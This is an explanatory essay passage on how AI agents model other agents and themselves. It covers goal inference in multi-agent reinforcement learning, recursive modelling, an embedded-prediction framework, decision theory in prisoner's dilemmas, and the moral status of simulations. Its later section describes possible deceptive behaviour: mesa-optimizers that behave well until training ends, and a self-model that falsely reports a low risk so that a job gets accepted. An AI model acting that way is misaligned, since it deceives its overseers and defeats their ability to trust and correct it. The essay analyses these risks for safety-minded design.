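Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed the other approach for two-player games in which neither player knows the other's goal. Each player's policy is a network with three inputs:

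action probabilities = *f*(state of the game, own goal, estimate of the other player's goal)

To choose a move, the agent runs its network with its own position and goal as inputs. To model the other player, it runs the same network from the other player's position, with a guessed goal in place of its own. It then adjusts the guess, without changing the network's parameters, to make the other player's actual move more probable. In most of the experiments, the agent repeated this adjustment ten times after each move.

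For example, suppose the other player wants orange, cyan or red coins, and has just moved left. If the agent would have moved left 70% of the time when seeking orange, 20% when seeking cyan and 10% when seeking red, orange is the best guess. Later moves can change this guess.

In the coin game, each player had one of three colours as its goal, and there were four coins of each colour. Both players received the same reward, which was the square of the number of coins collected in one player's colour, plus the square of the number in the other's, minus the square of the number in the third colour. A pair that collected four coins of each goal colour and none of the third would earn 4² + 4² = 32 points. A pair that collected four coins of one goal colour, two of the other and two of the third colour would earn 4² + 2² − 2² = 16.

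Agents that inferred their partner's goal collected clearly more coins in the partner's colour than in the useless colour. Three kinds of comparison agent collected equal numbers of both. Two of these had learned to predict the partner's next move correctly about half the time, but this didn't help them identify the right coins.

In another game, the players competed for scarce ingredients. Agents that inferred goals won about 75% to 80% of games against the comparison agents, which won 15% to 20%. The goal-inferring agents lost heavily to an agent that was given its opponent's true goal. In a third game, one player had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other, and inferring goals helped less. An agent could use its own policy to model a partner at the switch only after learning to do that job itself. Across the three games, the agents correctly identified the other player's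 goal in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes.

One comparison agent used a separate network to predict the other player's actions, but that network produced no explicit guess about the player's goal. The better results from reusing one's own policy may therefore have come from the guess rather than the reuse. A fairer comparison would give the separate network the same list of possible goals and train it to choose between them.

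Reusing the policy adds no parameters, but it takes extra computation because each adjustment involves another pass through the network. Raileanu and colleagues report that their agents took longer to train than the others for this reason.

### How the two methods mislead

An agent that uses its own policy as its model of another agent will explain every difference in behaviour as a difference in goals. Suppose the invoicing agent skips records that fail a check because it has no tool for investigating them. The database agent has such a tool and would skip records only to save time. It would therefore infer that the invoicing agent values speed, and might wrongly expect it to sacrifice accuracy for speed in other tasks. Blandfort and Pawar found a hint of similar projection in language models. When the models predicted another model's knowledge, their predictions were closer to their own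 scores than to the other model's.

Raileanu and colleagues leave agents with different abilities and partners the agent hasn't met in training to future work. Their experiments suit the method because the players had the same kind of network and learned the same game.

A separate network can learn that another agent lacks a tool, but only if its training included agents like that. It also can't detect differences that haven't yet affected behaviour. ToMnet hardly distinguished agents that could see a 7 × 7 area from those that could see 9 × 9, because they had mostly acted alike. Two invoicing agents could also have identical records until a database locks for the first time and they respond differently. As a compromise, a system could start from its own policy and correct it with data about the other agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest something similar as a next step.

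*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes two successors to ToMnet, Trait-ToM and ToMnet-G, which keep its three parts. Trait-ToM replaces the summary of an agent's character with "fast weights", parameters that the system sets anew for each agent it observes. Some later work measures how similar two agents are. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) gave agents a score for how similar they were to other players, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) had agents infer whether others shared their preferences. Such estimates could help an agent decide when its own policy is a reasonable model of another agent's.

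### "I model you modelling me"

The invoicing agent may also be predicting the database agent. To predict the invoicing agent accurately, the database agent then needs to model the invoicing agent's model of the database agent, which may itself contain a model of the invoicing agent, and so on.

The method of Raileanu and colleagues ends this regress after one step. When the agent runs its policy from the other player's position, it enters its own true goal as the other player's estimate of that goal, so the imagined opponent doesn't have to infer it. This simplification will be wrong early in a game, before the real opponent has seen enough moves to work out the goal. Other multi-agent learning methods predict how the other players will learn, but often assume that those players make no such predictions themselves.

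A designer can also choose how many levels to include. Suppose two agents each have to pick one of two backup servers, North or South, and both slow down if they pick the same one. An agent of depth 0 picks North by default. An agent of any greater depth assumes that the other agent is one level below it, and picks the server that the other will leave free:

| Depth | Predicted choice of the other agent | Own choice |
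|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | North |
| 1 | North | South |
| 2 | South | North |
| 3 | North | South |

Each choice is right if the agent's assumption about the other agent is right. But two agents of depth 1 both pick South, and two agents of depth 2 both pick North. Adding levels doesn't help unless the designer knows roughly how many levels the other agent uses.

As with nested self-models, using smaller models at each level can limit the total computation. Suppose an agent models five others, each of those models contains five more, and so on, with each model needing a tenth of the computation of the one above it. The nested models together then need as much computation as the main system. With ten other agents at each level, the total grows without limit as levels are added, but stopping after two levels would keep it to twice the main system's computation.

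### Treating oneself as part of the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* handles the regress without choosing a depth at which to stop it. It describes ideal agents whose predictions of themselves and each other can all be correct at once. This is similar to a fixed point where a report correctly predicts the behaviour that follows it.

In the framework, a *percept* is what an agent receives after each action, consisting of an observation and a reward. A *universe* λ assigns probabilities to the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent as well as its surroundings. The agent gives each possible universe a weight *w*(λ), and its prediction for a history *h* is the weighted average

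ρ(*h*) = Σ *w*(λ) λ(*h*)

This average contains a self-model, ρ(*a*|*h*), which predicts the agent's next action, and an environment model, ρ(*e*|*h*, *a*), which predicts the percept that follows. The agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule after every action and every percept. Self-AIXI, by contrast, keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about its environment, so observing its own actions changes only its beliefs about its policy.

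Suppose two database agents come from the same developer and share a policy, which is equally likely to be the careful or the hasty one from the Self-AIXI example. After one of them investigates once, it raises its forecast that it will investigate next time from 55% to 77%, as before. Because its beliefs about itself and the other agent are linked, it raises its forecast for the other agent by the same amount. An agent with separate beliefs would keep that forecast at 55%, even though its own action is evidence about what the other agent will do.

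The framework measures this link between an agent's policy π and its environment ν, which includes the other agents, as

*S* = log [*w*(λ) / (*w*(π) *w*(ν))]

In the example, each of the two universes has a weight of ½, and so does each policy and each environment considered alone. *S* is therefore log₂(0.5/0.25), or one bit. The total prediction error over any length of time is at most −log *w*(λ), which is one bit with linked beliefs and two bits with separate ones. The actual errors may differ by less than one bit.

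Agents that favour simple explanations tend to expect others to be like them, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. The paper proves that the standard mathematical version of this preference always produces some link between the agent and others in the agent's starting beliefs, but this doesn't show that real agents are similar.

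### Main theorems and assumptions

The first main theorem is about accuracy. Let υ be the true universe. It assumes a *grain of truth*, meaning that for some constant *C* above zero,

ρ(*h*) ≥ *C* · υ(*h*)

for every history *h*. If so, the total variation distance between the agent's predictions and the true probabilities shrinks to zero with probability 1. The true universe includes the agent and anyone who is modelling it, so its predictions of itself and of them become accurate together.

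The other theorem covers repeated games in which the players see every move and know their own rewards. It also assumes a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that each agent gives every action a nonzero probability after every history. This avoids the division by zero that arises when an agent is certain what it will do. The theorem states that after enough rounds the players very probably reach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, or come as close to one as required. In such an equilibrium, each player's policy is the best one given the player's beliefs about what each action indicates, and the player correctly predicts how the game will go.

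The equilibrium can be a bad one, because the agents' beliefs have to be right only about what actually happens, and an agent may never test its beliefs about the actions it avoids. If agents start with separate beliefs about themselves and others, the theory gives Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

A grain of truth is as hard to guarantee here as it was for Self-AIXI. If agent 1 adds agent 2's policy to the possibilities it considers, agent 1's best policy may change. Agent 2 then has to add this new policy, which may change agent 2's best policy, and so on. The paper defines a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that can reason about universes whose agents use the same predictor, and proves that one exists. This predictor avoids the endless revision for ideal agents, but it is not a program that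 a developer could give to the database agent.

### A prisoner's dilemma between similar agents

Linked beliefs can also change what an agent chooses. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. These are one player's rewards:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability *p*, whichever choice that is. If the agent counts its own choice as evidence about the other's, cooperating is worth 3*p* on average, and defecting is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better when

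3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, or *p* > 5/7

which is about 71%. For example, the agent might consider it possible that the other player is an exact copy, and expect anyone else to choose at random. It should then cooperate if the chance of a copy is above 3/7, or about 43%.

The objection is that the agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player is going to cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player is going to defect. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges actions only by their effects, so it should defect even against a copy. Under *evidential decision theory*, which the framework uses, an agent judges an action by what it should expect if it learns that it has taken that action.

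Its defenders reply that two exact copies with the same information can't make different choices, at least if nothing in their decisions is random. Neither player can then get 5 or 0, so either both get 3 or both get 1. A causal theorist can accept that copies who cooperate get more than copies who defect, and still hold that each copy would have got more by defecting, given what the other did.

Judging actions as evidence can also lead to odd choices. Suppose agents are more likely to investigate records when the damage is severe. Investigating is then evidence of severe damage, so an agent might skip the records to avoid that evidence, even though skipping them doesn't repair anything. The usual answer is that the agent has already read the error messages that its decision depends on, so the decision gives it no further evidence about the damage. The decision is still evidence about what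 a copy will decide, because an agent can know that they have the same inputs without knowing what it will conclude from them. It's harder to say how much evidence remains when the agents are similar but not copies.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives two reasons for choosing the evidential theory. The theory allows more cooperation, and it fits current AI models, which learn what tends to follow what and don't easily separate causes from correlations. Neither reason settles the dispute, since a causal theorist would deny that cooperating here is rational.

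The paper also shows how agents could discover that they are copies. Two identical agents play repeatedly for rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each cares only about the current round, so fear of retaliation gives neither a reason to cooperate. With these rewards, an agent cooperates once it believes that the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Suppose each initially thinks there is a 10% chance of this, and the chance that an unrelated player would have defected in every round so far halves with each of the first few rounds. Both agents defect at first, but their matching moves are evidence that they are copies. The probability that they are copies reaches 47% after three rounds and 64% after four, so both cooperate from the fifth round on. If more than one in nine unrelated players would always defect, the probability would never pass 50%, so the agents would never cooperate.

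A developer using this reasoning would need to know *p* for the specific decision. Two agents that agree on 90% of ordinary tasks may agree much less often about whether to cooperate, especially if their users have given them different instructions. The invoicing agent comes from another company, so the database agent would have little reason to assume a *p* above 71% without testing it.

### When the model is an agent itself

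To predict an agent that plans well, a model may have to do some planning itself. *Embedded Agency* warns that a system can end up with subroutines that pursue their own goals, either because it created them deliberately or because a search for good solutions happened to find them.

One example of a deliberate subroutine is an agent that builds houses and hands the stairs to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent cares only about stairs, it may produce excellent stairs that ruin the house. Its goal therefore has to refer back to the house, but if it had the whole goal of building houses, dividing up the task would achieve nothing. It is also hard to get a subroutine to do a job without rewarding it for merely convincing the rest of the system that it has done the job.

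The accidental case arises when training searches through so many possible programs that some of them also search for ways to achieve a goal. *Embedded Agency* calls these programs *mesa-optimizers*. For example, a process that selects for good pizza might find a mesa-optimizer whose goal is to knead dough. The two goals lead to the same behaviour during training, or the process would have selected a different program, but they can lead to different behaviour in new situations. A capable mesa-optimizer might work out that it is in training and behave well until training ends.

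*Embedded Agency* advises keeping such subsystems weak, contained or fully aligned with the main goal. A design also shouldn't depend on the main system outsmarting its parts, since their relative abilities may change. Designers could instead use subsystems that only compare options and don't pursue goals, although *Embedded Agency* argues that a powerful enough search will tend to favour solutions that pursue goals.

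For the database agent, containment could mean that the self-model has no tools and can return only the probabilities of investigating, skipping and stopping. A faithful copy of an agent with bad aims would have those aims too. This is useful for forecasting, as long as the program treats the copy's choice as a prediction and doesn't carry it out. The greater danger is a self-model that reports a falsely low chance of skipping, such as 5%, in the few cases where a low figure gets a risky job accepted.

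A smaller model has less capacity to plan, and a short program has less room for a hidden exception. But *Embedded Agency* shows that being small provides little certainty. Suppose a program should print only ones, and a single zero is a disaster. Among programs of a given length that eventually print a zero, the longest wait before the first zero grows faster with length than any computable function. For all but very short programs, no practical amount of testing can therefore rule out a late failure. Limiting a program's computing time doesn't solve this, because a slightly longer program can run much longer before it prints a zero.

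A smaller subsystem also has to work with a simpler version of the main system's goal, which makes a mismatch more likely. So I expect a smaller self-model to do less harm if its goal is wrong, but not to be more likely to have the right goal.

### Whether a simulated agent could be wronged

A detailed model of a person might also matter morally for its own sake. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that a mind's moral status doesn't depend on whether it runs on neurons or silicon. If that is right, and a system predicts a person by simulating their mind in enough detail, the simulation might have experiences. A system that simulated thousands of frightened people to predict their reactions could cause suffering, and it would end each of those minds when it deleted the simulation.

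The argument depends on the claim that the right computation is enough for experience, which many philosophers reject. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and a simulated person might show all the signs of pain without feeling any. Defenders reply that a simulated calculation still gives a real answer, and that experience may be more like a calculation than like a storm. Nobody has a test that could decide between these views.

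Even if the claim is correct, prediction may not require that much detail. ToMnet described the character of some of its neural-network agents with eight numbers, which seems too few to contain another mind. But a full-size copy of a language model has the same network as the main system, so if the main system can have experiences, the copy presumably can too.

A smaller model leaves out more of the original, which probably lowers the chance that it has experiences. But without knowing which processes matter for experience, a developer can't be sure that shrinking the model removes them, since distillation preserves whatever helps to reproduce the behaviour. Smaller models also need less computation, so developers may run more of them. If a copy needs a hundredth of the computation and a developer runs it a hundred times as often, the total risk falls only if each run is less than a hundredth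 as likely as a run of the original to involve a being that can suffer.
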